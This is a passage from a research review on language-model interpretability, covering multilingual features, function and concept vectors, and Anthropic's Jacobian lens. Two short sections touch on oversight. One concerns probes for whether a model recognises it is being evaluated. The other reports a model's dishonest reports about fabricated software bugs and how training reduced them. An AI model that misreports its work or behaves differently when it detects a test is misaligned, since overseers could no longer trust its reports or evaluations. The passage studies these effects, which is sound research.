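| Animal sounds | Add the vector for another animal's name, minus the original's | Answers to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted as intended |

The sentiment result is the weakest because every shift the English words produced was smaller than the standard deviation across the ten runs. The code and colour results are more convincing, partly because merely making the model more likely to output the injected word would not explain them. In the code experiment, the model wrote "0" rather than "start". In the colour experiment, an answer counted only if the model also named the untouched colour correctly.

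### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Even if languages share a representation space, a model could still process each one with separate circuits. Lindsey and colleagues examined this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and for antonyms that worked across the languages, and others that tracked the prompt's language. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified circuits for all three, so the circuits were similar but not identical.

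The researchers could change the operation, the word it applied to, and the language separately. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the language features changed only the language of the answer. The researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural activation, which suggests that they had found only part of the mechanism. English also had a special role, because the multilingual features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

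To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. In the middle layers, paragraphs overlapped much more with their translations than with unrelated paragraphs. The overlap between translations was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for languages with different writing systems. Anthropic also says that shared circuitry increases with model scale.

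The overlap also grows with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, for example if longer texts activate more features unrelated to meaning. To check, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared single sentences from English paragraphs and their French translations. The last sentences of translated paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences did, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs shared fewer. Both results fit the idea that the model builds a fuller and less language-specific representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text. Jermyn and Gurnee describe this result as preliminary.

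### Script, wording, language and meaning

Translation changes the language, the words and often the script together. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated these changes using Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic scripts. Converting between the two follows fixed rules and loses nothing. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases checked by native speakers, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token in Gemma-3-27B. The table shows the Jaccard overlap, averaged over all 62 layers.

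| What changes | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

If each text activates 15 features, an overlap of 0.39 means the two texts share about eight of them, compared with three or four for unrelated sentences. Meaning alone therefore accounts for a good part of the active set, and changing the script reduces the overlap least. The difference between the effects of changing the wording and changing the language is harder to interpret, because a translation also changes the words. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, so a more distant pair might overlap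 less.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that script has a mild effect. In Gemma-2-2B, text converted to the Latin alphabet shared few language-associated units with the same text in its native script, and almost none with English. But the study selected units for their association with a particular language, and those units are the most likely to depend on script. Karne also points out that romanised text is rare in the training data for most of these languages, whereas Serbian is naturally written in both Cyrillic and Latin.

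Individual features can be unreliable even when the sets of features overlap heavily. Karne picked features that had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. At layer 53, these features failed to fire on an English paraphrase 7.3% of the time, on Serbian in Latin letters 25.6% of the time, and on Serbian in Cyrillic 34.6% of the time. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" failed to fire on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier only when it was in Serbian Cyrillic. The selection favours English and Russian, so the measured gap between languages is an upper bound, but it does not favour either Serbian script over the other. Features failed more often on forms that are probably rarer in training data. Karne notes that a more general feature may fire in place of the missing one, in which case the model has not lost the content.

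### What remains of the surface

The representation of a sentence can carry its meaning and its form side by side. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tried to pull the two apart in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To approximate the syntax of an English sentence, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars" for "We must carefully observe the rules". To approximate its meaning, they averaged the vectors of its translations into six other languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector $X$ that lay along an average $C$:

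$$X \mapsto X-\frac{X\cdot C}{\|C\|^2}\,C$$

Two probes measured the damage. One identified the sequence of parts of speech, and the other tested whether the sentence's three nearest matches included its English paraphrase.

| Removed | Correct part-of-speech sequence | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning average | 85% | 66% |

The meaning average contained no English sentences, yet removing it made English paraphrases harder to match. This is good evidence that part of what marks two English sentences as equivalent is shared with Arabic, Chinese, Turkish and the other languages used. Meaning and syntax were not fully separated, though. On another measure, based on which sentences are each other's nearest neighbours, removing the syntax average did reduce the similarity of paraphrases, while removing the meaning average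 hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same syntax. The two averages together explained at most about 40% of the vectors' squared length. The sentences had at most ten words, and the researchers did not test whether these directions affect what the model writes.

Surface and meaning are harder to separate for numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from the difference between the numbers' logarithms, which tracks their size, and the edit distance, which is the number of digits one must change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. The distance in size alone explained about 61% of the variance, and adding edit distance raised this to 73%. The models therefore treated 100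 and 200 as somewhat alike because they differ by one digit.

Telling the models to treat the inputs as integers reduced but did not eliminate the contribution of edit distance. Ratings are behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about representations, but Marjieh and colleagues also found both edit distance and numerical distance reflected in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They built a practical test from triples such as 331, 231 and 357, where 331 is closer to 357 in value but closer to 231 as a string. The bias towards strings led to some wrong choices.

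Knowledge of whether a statement is true also seems to depend on familiar phrasing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in ten models. They then added typos, reordered clauses, negated the statements or translated them into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered versions. The probes separated true from false less well as the text became less like the model's training data. Each probe was tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, so a failure to transfer between kinds of text can't fully explain the decline. But a model may fail to extract the meaning of a badly garbled sentence, which is different from representing that meaning in a form tied to particular words.

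### Function vectors and concept vectors

All these studies vary the text that expresses a meaning. Others keep the relation between words the same and vary the format of the task. The main ones use in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a capable model given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" answers "dirty", so it must have picked up in some form that the task is to give opposites.

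One way to locate this information is to patch attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The researcher first spoils the pattern, for example with "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →". Copying in a head's average output $\bar a$ from intact prompts then gives the head's causal effect:

$$\text{effect}(a)=P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{spoiled prompt},\,a\leftarrow\bar a)-P(\text{dirty}\mid\text{spoiled prompt})$$

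Adding up the outputs of the attention heads with the largest effects gives a **function vector**. Inserting this vector can make the model perform a task even when the prompt contains no examples. For instance, inserting the antonym vector while the model reads "fast:" leads it to answer "slow".

Another way to find heads is representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, the researcher makes a table of the cosine similarities between its outputs on every pair of prompts. A second table has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation, regardless of format, and a 0 for every other pair. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables. For example, a head scores highly if its outputs are similar for all antonym prompts, whether English, French or multiple-choice, but differ from its outputs for prompts about categories. Adding up the outputs of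 the highest-scoring heads gives a **concept vector**.

In Llama 3.1, Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors for open-ended prompts clustered by relation across languages, while those for multiple-choice prompts clustered together whatever relation they tested. Concept vectors built from only three heads were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. The researchers chose the heads for this stability, which partly explains the similarities.

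*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the comparison to seven relations and to Qwen 2.5 models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when they came from different formats. The two methods also selected mostly different heads. Their top-20 lists shared at most four heads in any of the four models, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.

Steering is a more independent test. The 2026 study mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, then gave the query "salty →". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured a French answer and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after the researchers added an antonym vector.

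| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, such as "sucré" and "doux", and the bracket begins an answer such as "(b)". So the function vector carried both the relation and the format of its source, while the concept vector had much the same effect whatever its source.

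This result comes from one query, and concept vectors usually have weaker effects. They are especially weak when the prompt contains no examples. In the 2025 experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors produced the right answer in this setting 58% of the time, compared with 2% for concept vectors. Concept vectors also sometimes encoded the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors may detect a relation that function vectors then apply, or that they may belong to a largely redundant backup circuit, but their experiments do not show which explanation is right.

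### No invariant vectors for "previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", using three versions of each task. One asked for the neighbour of an item in a familiar list, as in "Monday → Tuesday". The other two showed a row of letters or words with a star in it and asked for the item before or after the star, ignoring dots. No head scored above 0.16 for these concepts, while the best score for the verbal relations was 0.75. The vectors grouped by the kind of list or by whether the items were words or letters.

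The 70B model still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions correctly, so it did not need a shared representation to do well on familiar lists. Opiełka and colleagues link the missing representation to failures on less familiar lists. They gave the model letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", each with its own alphabet. Accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% after two changes to the order of the letters, and zero after ten.

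This suggests, but does not show, that the model lacks the concepts. The analysis detects only representations that appear as similar directions, and the researchers acknowledge that "next" could have a nonlinear representation. They tested only two models of one family. The tasks also differ more than the versions of the antonym task do. Finding the day after Monday means recalling a memorised order, while finding the letter after a star means locating a position in the prompt. People use the word "next" for both, but a system could handle each well with a separate mechanism. The link to the puzzles is also only a correlation, since no one has shown that supplying the missing representation improves accuracy.

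### Shared across languages, tied to format

The multilingual and task-format results are compatible. Lindsey and colleagues used the same prompt format in every language, so their results do not show whether the antonym features would also be active in multiple-choice prompts. They also separated the features for the relation from those for the language, whereas a function vector adds together everything its heads write. A function vector could therefore contain a shared antonym component along with components for language and format. But if function vectors from two formats are nearly at right angles, any shared component is probably a small part of them.

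Anything that directly drives the output should depend somewhat on format. A translated antonym task still requires a word with the opposite meaning, but a multiple-choice version requires a letter. The heads behind the function vectors were most sensitive to whether the model had to generate an answer or extract it from the prompt. This would make function vectors proximal on the output side, without implying that the model fails to recognise the relation. But output format cannot fully explain the dependence, because *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that function vectors from written instructions and from examples relied on different, partly overlapping sets of heads for the same task.

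A feature that works in twenty languages may still depend on the layout of the prompt. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a test. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. It separated the two almost perfectly. But when Devbunova rewrote user requests in the style of a benchmark, for example as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as evaluations. It also missed every evaluation prompt written in a conversational style.

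A second probe, trained on data in which format and purpose varied independently, made the first error only 7.2% of the time and classified all the conversational evaluation prompts correctly. That suggests the activations contain information about more than layout. However, the conversational evaluation prompts were stand-ins taken from a dataset of dialogues, and the second probe was tested on data from the same sources as its training data. It may have learned to recognise the datasets rather than the purpose of the prompts, so its success is weaker evidence than the first probe's failure.

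## What do models represent that is neither in the prompt nor in the next word?

A representation that stays the same across languages may still only encode what the text says. Content that appears in neither the prompt nor the next word is better evidence of distance. One example is the Texas step between "Dallas" and "Austin", which took a detailed trace of a single prompt to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduced an easier way to search. Its method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

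The title refers to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes available to many other processes, including speech. The question of distance depends on whether the listed words name things the model uses but does not write, not on the comparison with that theory.

### From an activation to a list of words

Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at a middle layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The later layers pass the change on, and attention spreads it to later positions, so the final-layer vector shifts at position $t$ and at each later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the shift is approximately

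$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'}\approx D_{t,t'}\,\delta,\qquad D_{t,t'}=\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $D_{t,t'}$ is the Jacobian, a square matrix in which each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit change in one coordinate of the middle-layer vector.

Every pair of positions in every prompt has its own Jacobian. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic averaged them over the pairs in a thousand text samples of 128 tokens each, which gave one matrix per layer:

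$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\,[D_{t,t'}]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the samples and over all pairs in which $t'$ is the same as $t$ or later.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$, which stands in for all the remaining layers. They then apply the model's usual last steps, which are normalisation, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and a softmax:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

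The tokens with the highest scores form the readout. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream, called that token's J-lens vector.

The averaging matters because a direction can have different effects in different prompts. Suppose a direction represents spiders. If the question is whether the animal has eight legs, a push along that direction might raise the score of "yes" by 3 and the score of "spider" by 1. If the question is whether the animal is an insect, the same push might lower "yes" by 3 and raise "spider" by 2. From the first prompt alone, the direction would seem to promote "yes". Averaged over both prompts, its effect on "yes" is zero and its effect on "spider" is 1.5. The average keeps the general tendency to say "spider" and cancels the effect on "yes", which depends on the question. It does not need much data, since a lens built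 from ten prompts already beat the older methods.

The logit lens from the previous section is one of those methods, and amounts to setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix. It assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, so it works well late in the network but poorly earlier on. The tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates with a learned map for each layer, but that map is trained to match the model's final prediction, so the lens tends to skip to the answer. On a prompt whose answer was "red" and whose unstated intermediate step was Mars, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens gave "red" from about 38% of the way through the network.

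Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that was neither in the input nor the next token. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network, so the J-lens's readouts are not just early guesses at the next word.

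Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A map fitted to data learns whatever tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including associations the model has not yet computed. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, too small to make the model compute those associations.

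The contrast is less clean than this suggests. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average future final-layer state as a function $f$ of the activation $h$. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]=\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Real activations are not Gaussian, so a fitted map and the Jacobian can differ. The final state also depends on the other positions in the prompt, whose contents tend to vary together with $h$. A fitted map attributes some of their influence to $h$, while the Jacobian is computed with them held fixed. The tuned lens also targets the next token, while the J-lens targets an average over later positions. It is therefore unclear how much of the J-lens's advantage comes from using derivatives.

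### Mental arithmetic in the middle of "crookedly"

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. They applied the lens at the token "ook", partway through "crookedly", where the next token is "edly".

In the earlier layers with legible readouts, the top words were "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers showed "nine", the value of 3², and then "seven", the value of the whole expression. The words "answer" and "equals" appeared alongside these. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", which the model then wrote. The numbers nine and seven were in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence, and they appeared in the order a person would compute them. The logit lens also showed "nine" and then "seven" on the mental-arithmetic prompt used to compare the lenses,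 so such readouts do not depend on the new method.

When the prompt told the model to think about a target, the target reached the top of the readout in a substantial fraction of trials, compared with almost none when the prompt did not mention it. Mentioning the target without any instruction to think about it worked nearly as well, so much of the effect may be priming rather than instruction-following. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant reduced its presence in the readout, but forbidding the model to think about it had little effect.

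In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked nine Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Lindsey then measured, without the lens, how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with a vector for that word, taken from recorded activations. Every model represented the word in some layers. The representation was weaker, but still above baseline, when the models were told not to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it had much the same effect as a direct instruction.

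In some of the models, particularly newer ones, the trace of the word faded by the final layer, while in others it remained. A trace that remains could be a tendency to write the word that is too weak to produce it. This explanation is harder to apply where the trace faded, because such a tendency would show in the final layer.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in a readout, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. For soccer and rugby, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and calculated how much of each the activation contains, $c=V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse. They then swapped the two numbers and wrote the difference back:

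$$h\mapsto h+V(\sigma(c)-c)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the swap. If the activation held 3 units of soccer and 0.5 of rugby, it now holds 0.5 of soccer and 3 of rugby, and everything outside the plane of those two directions stays the same.

When researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout just before the model answered. When they swapped the "Soccer" vector for the "Rugby" vector, the model said "Rugby". This is weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond its next word, because it was about to name the sport anyway and the vectors are defined by their tendency to produce words.

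An injection experiment separated the concept further from its expression. The researchers told the model that they might plant a thought in its activations, then added the J-lens vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model named lightning when it reached the point in its reply where it identified the thought, and did not write the word before then. Across 100 concepts, the procedure worked in most trials. The vector seems to make a word available when a question calls for it, without pushing the model to say it everywhere.

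The most informative swaps replace steps that the model never states. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers gave "spider". Swapping spider for ant changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-hop questions like this, swapping the unstated step for a random alternative produced the answer that fit the alternative 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

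The researchers also asked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the activation. A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can describe almost any activation. The researchers therefore defined the **J-space** more narrowly, as the set of activations that can be built from positive amounts of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in that set.

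For each concept, they took the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vectors accounted for only 6–7% of their variance. For the two-hop questions, they built a vector for each unspoken step from prompts that implied it in various ways, and the J-space part accounted for roughly 10–15% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps with the J-space part and the remainder separately.

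| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new word in top five | Two-hop task: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest of the vector, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The naming results partly follow from the definition of the J-space part as the part of the vector best described by directions that produce words. The two-hop results follow less directly, because the model has to turn "ant" into "6". The rest of the vector also had some effect on these questions, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers held the J-space coordinates fixed. The rest of the vector therefore seems to act mainly by changing the J-space at later layers.

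In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer ("8"). This is evidence against one possible flaw, that the vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

Stronger evidence comes from the arithmetic prompt "(4+17)*2+7", for which the readouts showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The effect of 63 depended on the step it replaced, so the swap was not simply pushing a particular answer. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, however, so the first addition apparently took place outside the J-space.

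One vector can also serve several computations. The same swap of France for China changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, for the language to Chinese and for the continent to Asia. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of the 48 country cases and none of the 48 number cases. Failures were most common where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens. In these questions, the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the vectors for the number words.

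### Replications on open models

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tried to repeat the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from 25 prompts. Their results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Intermediate concepts in prompts with typos | Replicated |
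| Swapping the word the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
| Two-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyme planning and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result matters most, because it could have a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without representing France as an intermediate step. Swapping France for another country would still change the answer, because it would change the Frenchness. The difference in depth between the two swaps counts against this explanation in Claude. The evidence from Qwen did not rule it out, and Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to require separate steps.

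The core claim is that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the J-lens approximates. Nanda still considers this claim well supported despite the failures on rhyme and arithmetic, which he says may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model. The evidence for the detailed properties of this memory is narrower. It comes mostly from Claude models, whose weights are not public, and from the company that built both the models and the lens.

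The basic readout is easier to reproduce. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, applied both lenses to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layers 22 to 24, although it would make no sense as the next word. The test used one prompt and no intervention, so it shows only that the J-lens can read the concept at an earlier layer than the logit lens can. Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools, hosts a similar demonstration on Qwen.

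### What the model can do without its J-space

If the J-space holds the intermediate steps of reasoning, removing its contents should damage some tasks much more than others. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions over a range of layers. They did not remove directions for words among the ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, using three versions of the removal that covered different ranges of layers.

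Five tasks survived even the heaviest version almost unharmed:

- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge
- picking the odd one out
- finding an answer within a given passage
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Performance on seven other tasks fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact. These tasks were decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, reasoning in several steps, translating and writing sonnets.

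The remaining two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The model's score fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing the steps down means the model no longer has to hold them internally.

They describe the division as one between automatic and flexible processing. The list also fits a simpler division: the model does well when it only has to choose among given options or copy from the prompt, and poorly when it has to produce the content itself. For example, it failed on trivia questions, even though these often require recalling only one fact. The removal could also damage longer answers more directly, because it spared candidates for the next token but not words due a few tokens later. The mathematics result is evidence against that being the full explanation, since the written-out solutions were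 longer but were damaged less.

On ordinary text, the removal changed most next-word predictions far less than it changed answers to multi-step questions. Where it did matter, the model's output stayed fluent but became generic. In one case the output no longer reflected the topic of a clinical paper, and in another it no longer reflected the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The model had to infer both from the surrounding text.

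A more targeted experiment tested several tasks that depend on the same fact. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks, including those that the swap did not affect. Finding a concept in the J-space is therefore not enough to show that the model is using it for the task.

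### Is a word the model could say still part of the output?

The J-lens identifies directions by the words they tend to produce. A sceptic could say that "nine" in the middle of "crookedly" is just a muted tendency to say "nine", distant from the next token but still tied to possible output. The neuroscientists who developed the brain version of workspace theory make a related point in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The search selected for concepts the model could report, so it is no surprise that the model can report the contents of J-space. In their view, the discovery is that the model also uses these contents in reasoning.

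Yan and colleagues examined how close to the output the lens's directions are anchored. In Qwen3-8B, they measured how strongly a change at position $t$ affects the final layer at position $t'$, using the squared size of the Jacobian for that pair:

$$E_\ell(t,t')=\|D_{t,t'}\|^2$$

The average in the J-lens covers all later positions, but a small share of the position pairs contributed most of the total. Some of the strongest pairs linked a position to itself or to its close neighbours, and others involved a few special positions that influenced many others or were influenced by many. A J-lens vector is therefore defined in large part by its effect on the text immediately ahead. Yan and colleagues tried to separate the short-range predictions from the concepts by masking the nearby pairs, but the two got better or worse together.

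The weaker, longer-range effects may still account for much of the J-lens's usefulness. Nanda concludes from Anthropic's comparison of variants that a lens built from effects on the current position alone is only mildly better than the logit lens, and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from effects on later tokens. The way a direction is found also does not determine when the model uses it. The vector for "nine" may be derived from contexts where "nine" comes next, but it was active at "ook", where no number was expected next.

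Another experiment tests the objection more directly by requiring the model to avoid the word. The researchers gave Claude a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then asked it to name either the country described or a country that was *not* described. Removing the vector for "France" in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as one would expect if the vector were a tendency to say the word. Removing it in earlier layers had little effect when the model was asked to name the country described, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector for another country had a much smaller effect. The results cover 63 such items. In the earlier layers, then, the vector helps the model keep track of what not to say, rather than pushing it to say the word.

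What a model could say seems linked to what it represents silently. Gurnee and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 unfinished tasks, each followed by a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only on replies that applied ethical principles. In later tests that didn't ask for reflection, its average dishonesty score in reports about fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its readouts, and removing the vectors for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25. Nanda finds the result interesting but weak as evidence for the workspace account, since other theories of how models work would also predict it.

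The lens also misses content that is distant from the text but not in a form the model is ready to put into words. When Claude continues a passage with fixed line widths, it breaks the lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length, but no numbers appear in the readouts. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. Similarly, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a probe for tense, but the word "past" ranked far down in the lens's readout.

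The lens has one vector per token, so it misses any concept for which the vocabulary has no single token, even if the model represents that concept. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each stand for a whole phrase. Nanda, Blank and Bhatia noticed that some of these, with meanings such as "what does this mean", appeared in readouts on ambiguous text, including puns, crossword clues and lines of verse not yet recognisable as a poem. When they steered against these tokens, the model more often missed a pun or failed to continue a rhyme. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of the benefits of eggs. The finding is preliminary, because they tested only two hand-picked prompts of each type and just removing the directions had little effect. If the finding holds up, the model represents something like the need to work out what a text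 means, and an English-only vocabulary might have had no single token for it.

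## At which layers are representations farthest from input and output?

During mental arithmetic, the lens readouts moved from intermediate results to the next word fragment to be written. This fits a common picture of transformers, in which early layers hold the input, middle layers hold abstractions and late layers prepare the output. The first and last layers are close to text by construction, but it is less clear where the middle begins and ends, and whether its representations are especially abstract.

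### Three bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens vectors of every pair of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method tabulates how similar each layer's vectors are to one another, then measures how well the tables from two layers agree. The layers fell into an early block covering about the first third of the model, a long middle block and a short late block. The researchers call these the sensory, workspace and motor blocks. They note that the transitions are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes them look sharper than they are.

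Four statistics put the boundaries near 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The first is next-token accuracy, or how often the lens's top words include the token the model predicts next. It is near zero through most of the early band, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers, where the lens mostly shows what the model is about to output.

The second is excess kurtosis, which measures whether a readout singles out a few words. If $s$ is a token's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, then

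$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(s-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}-3$$

Excess kurtosis is zero for scores that follow a bell curve, and about 4.7 if ten scores out of 100,000 instead lie 15 standard deviations above the average. In Sonnet 4.5, it stays near zero for the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls again at the end.

The third statistic, persistence across positions, measures how much more often the lens's top word stays the same between nearby positions than it would if the positions were shuffled. A topic or an intermediate result can last for many tokens, while the next token changes constantly. Persistence is close to the shuffled level in the early band, high in the middle, and low again in the final layers.

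The fourth, effective dimensionality, describes the lens vectors, not the activations. It is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of the variance among those vectors. In the early layers this fraction is small, so the vectors for all words lie in a small part of the space. The fraction rises sharply at the first boundary and less at the second.

Gurnee and colleagues warn that the empty early band could be an artefact, because all four statistics depend on the lens. The early layers may hold nothing that the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form the lens can't detect. The low dimensionality fits the second explanation too, because an early direction's effects could largely cancel out in the lens's average if they vary from prompt to prompt.

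### Blending two countries

To check the first boundary without the lens, the same researchers gave the model a token that was partly one country and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the blank with a blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B+\alpha e_A$, and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. At each layer, they measured how far the activation $h_\alpha$ at the blended token had moved from pure B towards pure A:

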